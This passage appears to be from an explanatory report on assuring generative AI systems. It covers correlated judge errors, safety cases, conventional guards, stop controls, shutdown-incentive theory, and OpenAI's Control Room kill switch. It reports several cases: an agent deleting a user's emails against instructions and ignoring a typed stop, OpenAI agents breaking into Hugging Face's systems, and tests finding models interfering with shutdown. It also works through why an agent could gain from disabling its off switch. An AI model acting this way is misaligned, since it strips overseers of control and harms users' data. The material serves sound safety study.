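Part of this correlation may come from the answer key. If the key is wrong or the case is debatable, every good judge appears to make the same error, and this affects accurate judges most because they make few other errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the result on the general set, but they did not identify the cause. Using a judge from another company does not seem to solve the problem. Using a different kind of AI judge may not solve it either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specially for judging.

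The strong models shared few errors with the weak ones, so a mixed group of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the weak judges also made many more mistakes, and on the general set the mixed group's majority was right slightly less often than the three strong models. A developer who adds a judge for variety has to check that the benefit outweighs the loss of accuracy.

Redundancy looks somewhat better when models write programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with the same missile specification and AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs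 contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too large.

A vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. This overstates the benefit for a typical program, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average is about 173. Voting was therefore very good at removing the effect of one bad program, but only moderately good at removing mistakes that many programs shared. Voting cannot improve on the 27 of the 48 programs that never failed, but the developer of a new program would not know in advance whether it would fail.

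### Safety cases

Because no single test can show how reliable a generative system is, some developers now collect different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries where one accident can kill many people. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended requiring every operator to submit a safety case to the regulator. Operators of nuclear and chemical plants in Britain already wrote similar documents. In a safety case, the operator must explain why a particular installation is safe, rather than only show that it follows a list of rules.

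A safety case is made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim states what is supposed to be true, such as "the tank will not overflow more than once in 2,000 years". Evidence is facts such as test results and failure records. An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones until each is simple enough for the evidence to support directly.

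The main criticism of safety cases is that someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think so, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, has argued for this reason that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case, completed not long before, had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the work as paperwork. The review held that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident, and did not conclude that safety cases should be abolished.

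An explicit argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case about scheming, for instance, could point out that it did not define "model". This safeguard depends on reviewers who are independent, know the technology and can stop the project.

The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release. OpenAI took up the idea after its AI agents broke into systems in July 2026 belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any further training of the most advanced models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and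 acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. During training, when the company knows least about how the model behaves, the safety case relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model. After release, it relies more on the model's own good behavior and on controls in the product. An oil company has to convince a regulator, but OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is sufficient, though its safety advisers and a committee of its foundation's board may examine the decision.

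The claim in a safety case for the health website might be that fewer than one in 100,000 of its answers about medicines contains a dangerous dose. The argument for this claim could have four steps.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test questions resemble what patients ask. | The company drew 300,000 of them at random from last month's real questions. |
| None of the answers contained a dangerous dose. | Three language models judged every answer and found none. |
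| The judges would have noticed a dangerous dose. | Pharmacists checked 3,000 of the answers, chosen at random, and also found none. |
| Patients use the same version that the company tested. | The company has not changed the model, its instructions or its documents since the test. |

If all four claims are true, the rule of three supports the figure of one in 100,000. The third claim is the weakest. The pharmacists themselves checked only 3,000 answers, which is too few to rule out rates below one in 1,000. The remaining factor of 100 depends on the judges, which may have learned the same outdated dose from the same sources as the model they judge. If the site answers 100,000 such questions a day, the claimed rate would mean one dangerous answer a day, but there could be up to 100 based on the pharmacists' check alone.

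The company could strengthen this step by planting wrong doses among the answers and counting how many the judges catch. That would measure how well the judges detect the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant, which are probably not the ones that the judges and the model both make. The alternative is for pharmacists to check all 300,000 answers, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each and would have to be repeated whenever the company changed the model.

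## Can a conventional safety system be built around a generative one?

If testing cannot show that a model is reliable enough, a designer can try to build a product whose safety doesn't depend on the model. Engineers already do this with other parts they cannot verify, by putting a simpler mechanism between the part and the hazard and verifying that mechanism separately. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that engineers developed much the same methods years ago for bought-in software of uncertain quality, for example in cars.

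### A language model in charge of a boiler

Suppose a laundry has a steam boiler, and a language model chooses its pressure every 15 minutes from the day's orders, the weather and the price of gas. The laundry needs between 4 and 7 bar, and the boiler can safely hold 10. Three conventional mechanisms limit what the model can do:

- The burner's controller accepts only a number between 4 and 7. If it receives anything else, it keeps the last valid setting.
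- A pressure limiter with its own sensor cuts off the gas at 9 bar, and the burner stays off until somebody resets it.
- A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure reaches 10 bar and pushes it open. The valve needs no electricity, but it must be large enough to let steam out as fast as the burner can make it.

If the model writes 60 instead of 6, the controller rejects the number. If a bug lets it through, the burner keeps firing until the limiter shuts off the gas, and if the limiter is stuck, the relief valve opens. The limiter and the valve respond only to pressure, so the laundry can switch to another model without testing them again.

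The probability of failure on demand shows how much this achieves. Suppose the controller has no range check and the limiter, like the overfill protection on the storage tank, has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours and a perfect test every year.

| How often the model asks for a dangerous pressure | How often the limiter fails to stop it |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | Once in about 2,300 years |
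| All the time | Once in about 114 years |

In the second case, the pressure exceeds 9 bar as soon as the limiter fails, which happens once in a million hours. The model cannot make this happen more often, however bad it is. If the relief valve independently fails on one demand in 100, both devices fail together only about once in 11,400 years.

To rely on the figure of 2,300 years, the laundry would have to show that the model outputs a dangerous pressure setting no more than once in about 350,000 settings. By the rule of three, this takes more than a million settings without an error, or 30 years on one boiler. The figure of 114 years requires no evidence about the model.

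These figures apply only if the model cannot change the limits and the devices fail independently. If the controller and the limiter measured the pressure through the same narrow pipe, a plug of limescale could give both a false reading.

The devices also protect only against the hazard they measure. Suppose the model also sets the temperature of the tank that supplies the staff showers, and keeps it at 40 degrees Celsius to save gas. Legionella bacteria can grow in water at that temperature, but the pressure stays normal, so neither the limiter nor the valve reacts. A minimum temperature would solve this, but somebody has to think of the hazard before they can set one.

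### What a guard has to see

A pressure limiter measures the hazard itself, but a guard that reads written commands may not have the information it needs. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) showed this for factory machines.

Suppose an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat window. The machine has a light curtain, a row of beams that detects when somebody reaches in. The same command is safe if the beams are clear and dangerous if an arm is in the way. Taukoor and colleagues cite a spray-coating machine that already takes commands through a language model, with no safety check between the model and the controller.

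The main test used 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two states of the machine, one in which the command should be allowed and one in which it should be denied. In 12 pairs, the states differed in a single value, such as the level in the tank. Four language models judged each case, first from the command alone, then with the machine's safety rules, and finally with its current state as well. Each model answered five times, and its most frequent answer was used. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

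| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without the machine's state were luck, because the model received identical text for both cases and happened to answer differently. A better model could not have solved this, because a checker that always gives the same answer to the same text gets exactly one case of each pair right. A checker that randomly allows the command with probability q is right with probability q when the command is safe and 1-q when it is not, so it also gets one of the two right on average.

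Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this problem. The full test had 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe. Given only the command, the larger Mistral model denied everything and was right in 66 percent of cases, while the smaller one allowed everything and was right in 34 percent. Neither could distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones, so the difference in accuracy came entirely from the mix of cases.

Supplying the machine's state made a correct answer possible but did not guarantee it. The Llama model still denied 94 percent of the cases. A conventional program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules had defined the right answers, so this is not independent evidence of safety. Taukoor and colleagues recommend using the language model only to translate the command into a proposed action, then having another component read the machine's state from a trusted source and check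 the action against every applicable rule. The machine also needs to keep its own interlocks, because somebody may reach through the light curtain just after the check.

The rules alone were enough for some commands. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 commands with out-of-range values when given only the command, and 32 when also given the rules. Instructions to the translating model were less dependable. The translating model turned 30 of these 35 commands into proposed actions without a safety instruction, and still turned 7 into proposed actions when instructed to refuse unsafe commands.

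Taukoor and colleagues also tried two ready-made filters that look for harmful text. Neither received the rules or the machine's state.

| Commands flagged | Llama-Guard 3 | Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety depends on the machine's state | 0 of 28 | 12 of 28 |
| Value out of range | 4 of 35 | 27 of 35 |
| Labeled harmless | 2 of 49 | 26 of 49 |

Granite Guardian caught more of the dangerous commands but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. It could not have been checking the machine's state, so its flags on the dangerous commands are weak evidence of its ability to recognize a dangerous moment.

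The study was small, and Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves. They used fairly small models and ran no commands on a real or simulated machine. The models also received complete and current information about the machine, which a factory sensor may not always provide. Stronger models would probably use this information better, but they would still need it.

### Medical answers

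No instrument measures whether medical advice is dangerous. The nearest equivalent to the boiler's limiter is a program that finds each dose in an answer and compares it with a table of maximum doses approved by pharmacists. If the maximum is 10 milligrams, the program blocks an answer recommending 50.

But a dose within the adult limit may poison a small child, and ibuprofen, which is safe for most people, can cause serious bleeding in someone who takes a blood thinner. The checker needs to know the patient's age and other medicines, just as the factory's safety system needs the signal from the light curtain. If two patients ask the same question and get the same answer, but only one takes a blood thinner, a checker that sees only the question and the answer cannot be right about both. The most dangerous answer may not mention a dose at all, such as one that tells someone having a heart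 attack that the pain is probably a strained muscle.

The website could ask for the patient's age, weight and medicines, and then run a conventional program that checks for dangerous combinations, as pharmacies do. The program would still rely on the patient's answers being correct, whereas the limiter has its own sensor.

The designer could also restrict what the model can produce, which comes before guarding in the order of protective measures. For example, the model could choose a passage from leaflets that pharmacists have approved instead of writing an answer. This would prevent it from inventing a dose, though it could still choose the wrong leaflet.

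However, the website could no longer answer questions that the leaflets don't cover, and answering those may be why its owner wanted a language model. The laundry never needs pressures above 7 bar, so the controller can reject them without limiting the laundry's work. A guard blocks few useful outputs when a simple limit separates them from the dangerous ones. Medical advice is hard to separate this way because the same sentence can be useful to one patient and dangerous to another.

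### Guards or better models

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International argue that designers should rely on guards as far as possible and trust the AI as little as possible. They define assurance as a justified claim that harmful failures will stay below some rate, such as one in a million demands. In critical systems, engineers support such claims about conventional software with tests and a nearly complete understanding of how the program works. Nobody understands a neural network that well, because it learns its behavior from examples and its inner workings are opaque. Engineers must therefore rely on testing, which cannot establish very low failure rates by itself.

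Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think it infeasible to rely mainly on preventing faults in the AI, and they regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative. They recommend tolerating the faults by surrounding the AI with guards. A third strategy is to recover after a failure, which suits new technology when some failures are acceptable, but not when the harm would be irreversible.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues that training teaches a language model to suppress harmful and useless outputs, but that the remaining defects are individually rare and too numerous for training to remove them all. It calls aligning such opaque models an intractable problem. It recommends that governments regulate the finished system in the setting where it is used, and require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses.

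Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of designs, based on how much the designer relies on the AI's own good behavior. The laundry that plans for a pressure failure every 114 years does not rely on its model to behave well, while the one that plans for a failure every 2,300 years relies on it a good deal.

Some guards cannot work without AI. A guard that keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians has to recognize them, which is difficult with conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to reduce the trust placed in such a guard. It can use different AI from the main system, and engineers can assess it separately for narrow sets of conditions. They also suggest backing it up with one or more simpler guards, the last of them conventional. For example, the last guard could be a brake that responds to any solid object within stopping distance. It would not need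 to recognize pedestrians, but it would also stop the car for a traffic cone. Using different AI helps only if the two systems make different mistakes, and models that check one another often share their errors.

Language models raise a similar difficulty. Conventional software can check some of their outputs, such as a hospital's work schedule, by verifying that every shift has a nurse and that nobody works two shifts in a row. But Bloomfield and Rushby expect most outputs to need AI checkers, which they want to be different from the models they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. This is hard to achieve for medical advice, because showing that the checker is reliable requires the same expensive marking of answers as showing that the model is.

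A guard needs a definition of a bad output, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify for research, correspondence and most other office work. Where nobody can write that definition, the quality of the model is the main protection, which is the best argument for making the model itself dependable.

Improving the model also helps every product built on it, including those whose makers add no guards. External guards offer no protection once someone has stolen the model's weights. The large differences in how often current models cheat suggest that developers can influence a model's behavior considerably, even if they cannot make it perfect. A better model sets off its guards less often, so people have less reason to disable them.

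Bloomfield and Rushby agree that such improvements are welcome and necessary, but they complain that people trying to make AI trustworthy often fail to assess realistically what harm it could do and how much confidence its use requires. That seems fair, since a hospital cannot tell from a falling error rate whether the rate is low enough. For the boiler, it makes sense to focus on the guards, because engineers can verify a limiter but would need decades to verify the model. Medical advice needs both a good model and guards, but together they do not yet support a claim like one dangerous answer in a million.

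### Permissions, confirmation and undo

An agent that runs commands on a server can act only through other software, which can refuse the commands. In some ways, this makes it easier to guard than an agent that gives advice.

**Limited permissions** are the simplest guard. The operating system lets the agent's account use certain files and commands and blocks the rest. An agent that deletes old log files needs access only to the folder that holds them. If its access is limited to that folder, no command it writes can delete the customer records.

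This check is conventional software and does not depend on the model, but it is coarse because it restricts which folder the agent may change without accounting for whether anybody still needs a particular file. Taukoor and colleagues point out that their audit of missing information also applies to agents that use software tools. The same command to delete a folder may be harmless if there is a backup and disastrous if there isn't. A better guard would look for a recent backup before allowing the deletion.

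Narrow permissions also prevent some useful work. Each time a task needs another folder, the agent has to stop until somebody grants access. An owner who gets tired of this may give the agent access to everything, much as some woodworkers leave the blade guard off.

**Confirmation** means that a person must approve an action before it happens. Similarly, if one control on a machine can perform several different actions, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the machine to display the chosen action clearly and ask for confirmation where necessary. On a server, a conventional program should work out what the agent's command will do, because the agent's own description might contain the same mistake as the command. The program should then display the effect, for example "delete 4,312 files, last backup three days ago".

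Confirmation requests take attention. If an agent issues 200 commands a day and asks the user to confirm half of them, the requests take 25 minutes at 15 seconds each, and few people will read the hundredth as carefully as the first. Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these warnings. Many of the overrides were probably right, since irrelevant warnings are common, but a doctor who dismisses most warnings can easily dismiss an important one.

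A confirmation step should therefore apply only to actions that are both harmful if wrong and hard to undo, such as payments. If 4 of the agent's 200 commands meet both conditions, confirming them takes one minute a day. A filter as sensitive as Granite Guardian would be a poor way to select these commands, since Granite Guardian flagged 26 of the 49 harmless commands in the factory test.

Reversible operations limit the harm from mistakes. Instead of deleting a file, the server can move it to a holding folder for 30 days. It can keep the old version of every document the agent edits, and hold each email for ten minutes before sending it. Nobody has to approve these actions in advance, so the agent can work quickly.

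Keeping deleted files in a holding folder before erasing them takes storage, causes delay and adds some work, for instance when a customer has a legal right to have data erased. Somebody must notice a mistaken deletion before the holding period ends. The agent must not have permission to empty the holding folder or erase the backups, because one wrong command could then destroy both the files and the means of restoring them. Some actions cannot be undone, such as a payment that the recipient has already withdrawn and spent.

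### What the standards say

International standards now describe these arrangements but do not yet set detailed requirements for them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, is a technical report, which gives information and does not impose requirements. It notes that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It distinguishes three uses:

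| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| AI performs part of a safety function | A camera system recognizes a hand near a blade and stops the saw |
| A safety function without AI protects people from equipment that AI controls | A pressure limiter shuts off a boiler that a language model controls |
| AI helps to design and develop a safety function | A language model writes the program for the limiter's controller |

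In the middle case, the safety function contains no AI, so engineers can use existing methods for it. In the last case, a person or a conventional tool can examine the program before anyone uses it, though the model's mistakes may go undetected.

Using AI inside the safety function is harder to justify. Conventional methods for preventing systematic failures begin with a specification, but a machine-learning system gets much of its behavior from data. The report also warns that if a model keeps learning, its behavior moves away from what engineers have tested. Its control measures include both a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits and methods of making the AI components more reliable, so it doesn't favor either side in the dispute over guards.

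The IET's British guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), similarly finds that AI methods differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards, and that engineers will have to fill this gap with other safety arguments. Ladkin (2024), commenting on TR 5469 in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning subsystems for safety-critical uses.

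A successor, TS 22440, will turn the report into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. The requirements cover the same three uses and add the use of AI to verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Belliardi's *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2026) reports that all three parts were still in progress in May 2026. The comment period for a committee draft of the examples had closed on 11 April, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. There is no sign that any part has been published since.

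Belliardi, the secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation, explains why AI agents fit poorly into the usual approach. Their outputs can change for the same inputs, so engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident. Engineers may also have to retrain a whole model where they would once have repaired one component. He adds that manufacturers who use AI must still meet existing safety standards.

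### What the law requires of machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the law, gives 14 January, but a correction published in July 2023 changed the date.

The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act beyond a defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year in case the authorities ask for it. The risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's planned learning. Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions and the reasons for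 them to its operators.

A conventional guard can enforce a limit on a robot's movement. For example, a simple controller can cut power to a robot arm if it leaves its permitted area, whatever commands the AI sends. A limit on the robot's task is harder to enforce if the robot accepts spoken instructions, because the manufacturer must first specify which instructions belong to the task.

Independent assessment is required for six categories of product, and two of them concern machine learning. One is safety components with self-evolving behavior that perform safety functions. The other is machines with such systems built in, though the assessment covers only those systems.

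This gives manufacturers a reason to keep AI out of the safety function. A learning camera system that stops a machine when somebody reaches in needs independent assessment. These two categories don't apply if a language model only chooses the machine's speed and a conventional light curtain stops the machine.

The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model whose weights stay fixed after training. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonized standards for AI were available yet under the regulation. Until such standards are available, manufacturers may rely on standards that the EU recognizes under its AI Act, where these cover the same requirements. The EU also lets member states allow trials of high-risk AI in real conditions, provided they first adopt detailed rules for the trials.

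None of these rules apply to the health website or the server agent, because neither is a machine.

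## Can software that acts for itself always be switched off?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting messages anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*. The Open Legal Blog Archive reports that she had typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but that the deletions ended only when she killed the process on the computer. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails.

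The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue believes the size of the real one triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. In compaction, an agent replaces the record of its work with a shorter summary to make room for more. If the summary left out her instruction to wait, the model no longer had it.

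### Requests and stops

A typed "stop" is a request that the agent has to interpret. It joins the same stream of text as emails and earlier instructions, and it works only if the model reads it and then produces different output. If the agent reads new messages only between tasks, the request has no effect until the current task ends. If an operator kills the process instead, the operating system ends the program regardless of what the model would have written next. A machine's emergency stop is similarly independent of the controller and overrides it.

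Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) why a model's actions can be stopped from outside the model. A model that is asked to send an email only produces a request, and a conventional program with access to the account carries it out. Whoever controls that program can stop it by revoking its password, closing the account or cutting the connection.

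Stopping an agent does not cancel the requests it has already sent. If it has sent a mail server a request to delete 500 messages, the server may finish deleting them after the agent has stopped. A task the agent scheduled for midnight, or a second agent it started on another machine, may also still run. Many servers automatically restart a program that has ended, so the stop has to stay in force until somebody resets it. Stopping at the wrong moment can also leave a job half done. For example, an agent replacing a firewall's rules might be stopped after it has deleted the old rules but before it has added the new ones.

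Built-in stop controls can be less complete than they look. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used open-source packages for building agents. None guaranteed that an agent would take no controlled action while paused, as users would expect. Suppose an agent is working on two tasks at once and asks for permission to delete a folder. The request pauses that task, but the other task may send an email before the user responds, and refusing permission then is too late to stop the email. *Stop Means Stop* reports this flaw in all five packages that ask for approval before an action. It is like a stop button that stays pressed while the machine keeps running. Checking each action just before it leaves the program would be safer than checking one task.

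### Why a system could have a reason to avoid being stopped

Yue's agent may have lost an instruction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers a different problem, in which an agent chooses whatever best achieves its goal and the stop button is an obstacle to that goal.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a job and none if it is stopped. If there is a 30 percent chance that someone will press the off button, leaving the button alone is worth 7 points on average. If the agent loses 1 point by disabling the button, disabling it is worth 9. The agent would prefer to disable the button even without any fear of being switched off, because being stopped would keep it from finishing the job.

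The designer could give the agent points for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but it is hard to choose the right number.

| Points for shutting down when the button is pressed | What the agent gains from |
|---|---|
| 8 | Preventing the press |
| 10 | Neither |
| 12 | Causing the press |

Soares and colleagues examined a method that sets the reward to exactly what the agent would otherwise have expected to earn, here 10 points. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause the button press. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, and will remove it if doing so saves effort worth even a hundredth of a point. Nor does it have any reason to make sure that other agents it builds will obey the button. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that avoids all these problems and otherwise does its job well, but none of the designs they examined met every requirement.

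### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposes making the agent uncertain about what people want. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Because the agent is uncertain, a person's objection gives it useful information.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. The agent is trying to do what is best for the person but does not know which value is correct.

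- If it acts, the average result is 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If the person always decides correctly, deferring is the best option, worth an average of 6 compared with 2 for acting without asking, so the agent has a reason to leave the off switch alone. Now suppose the person decides wrongly with probability q. Blocking some good actions lowers the average by 6q, and allowing some bad ones lowers it by another 4q. Deferring is then worth 6 - 10q, which beats acting only when q is below 0.4.

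The same calculation works for other probabilities. If the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, deferring beats acting only when the person's error rate, q, is below 1 - p, the error rate the agent expects if it acts alone.

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the agent acts |
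|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40 percent |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10 percent |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1 percent |

A confident agent therefore has little reason to let a fallible person switch it off. If its confidence is justified, this is arguably the right result, because the person's interference would do more harm than good on average. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the agent is confident and wrong.

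Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that an agent may ignore an order to stop if its programmer mistakenly leaves the correct goal out of the possibilities it considers. The agent may become confident in a wrong goal and treat the order as uninformative. Carey argued for systems that obey a shutdown order as long as one small, verified part works, instead of relying on everything the agent believes about human goals. This is close to the argument for putting a simple guard around a complex model.

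The agent also gains nothing by waiting once it thinks it understands the person's wishes, because a person's objection affects its decision only while the agent could learn something new from it. Today's language models don't choose their actions by calculating these averages, so the game shows what incentives a certain kind of agent would have, but it can't be used to predict how a particular product will behave.

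### Other proposals

According to Perez, *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, proves that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when this requires some sacrifice. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can make this worse. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between being stopped early and being stopped late, but still to prefer doing more work to doing less in the time they have.

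Suppose an agent writes reports, and there is an even chance that somebody will switch it off at noon. It could spend an hour disabling its off switch, and then it would certainly run until evening.

| | Reports if stopped at noon | Reports if stopped in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 3 | 8 |
| Disables the button | 2 | 7 |

An ordinary agent compares the average number of reports, which is 5.5 if it leaves the button alone and 7 if it disables it, so it disables the button. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes with the same stopping time. Disabling the button produces one fewer report in both columns, so the agent leaves it alone.

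Being unable to rank two options is different from the indifference that Soares and colleagues studied. An indifferent agent will choose whichever option comes with even a tiny bonus, but someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in medicine won't choose medicine just because it pays a dollar more. This approach works only if disabling the button always takes some time or resources. If it took none and also made the agent slightly faster, the agent would produce more reports in both columns and would have a reason to disable the button. It is also uncertain whether training can reliably give a language model such preferences.

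Perez also describes computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's idea for an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak agent cannot achieve this, so it pursues its secondary goal, which is to do the work people give it. An agent able to escape its restrictions would switch itself off, much as a relief valve opens when the pressure is too high. Perez points out that this works only if the developers then stop building stronger systems. The design also seems to have the problem of the 12-point reward, since an agent with this goal might misbehave until somebody switches it off.

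*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) proves that agents that would each accept human control when alone may not accept it as a group. Competition is one possible cause. Suppose two companies' agents are after the same order, with the values from the earlier game and perfect human judges. If both wait for approval, each has an even chance of getting the order, which is worth 3 on average. If both act immediately, each gets 1. If only one waits, it loses the order and gets nothing. An agent that expects its rival to act immediately therefore has a reason to do the same, even though both would do better if both waited.

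Controlled tests have found some models interfering with shutdown, as Perez reports. This does not establish that models resist being stopped in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

A stop that acts outside the model does not need the model's cooperation, provided that the model cannot tamper with it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes such a system for the company's research. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

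1. A researcher starts a job, and the job gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If somebody has ordered a stop, the engine refuses and the job gets no more output.

The engines also reject every request if Control Room breaks down, so the model's output depends on continuing permission, as a relay depends on current. But a fault in Control Room can interrupt all the research that relies on it. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because there are few of them and they work alike, whereas researchers' own programs vary and change often.

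The 35 seconds come from a cache, a store of recent answers that the engines use so they don't have to query Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. An agent that issues one command a second can issue 35 more in that time, but noticing the problem and deciding what to do may take much longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring rules from August that require an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the job. The same agent could issue 3,600 commands in that hour. OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

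CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research job may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the model has already written and started could therefore continue. Control Room also cannot reach a copy of the model on someone else's computers. OpenAI uses separate controls for its public products.

### Who stops an AI system in practice?

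Whoever notices a harmful agent may have no control over it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI traced them to its own tests four days later.

Perez studied how often anyone stops AI systems that cause harm, using some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection. Two language models from different companies classified each report independently, under rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, about 80 percent involved no stop. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element depended on the kind of harm:

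- With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could usually have intervened in practice, but nobody had clear legal authority.
- With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means of stopping the system was mostly missing.

The 80 percent is not the failure rate of an off switch, because the database contains only reported harm and probably misses many cases in which a user stopped a system in time. A forged video may also do its damage after the program that made it has finished, when there is nothing left to stop. The two language models may have made some of the same mistakes in classifying the reports. The study is more useful as evidence that the missing element varies, so a law requiring every developer to install a switch would address only some cases.

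Existing law barely covers who may use a switch. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other documents on AI governance and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. But the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need, or when the system may start again.

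### The proposed American laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September 2026. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Many headlines associated the order with a "kill switch", but it did not require companies to install one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down.

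The resulting report recommends that developers show they can shut down their models in an emergency and that the state be able to order a shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

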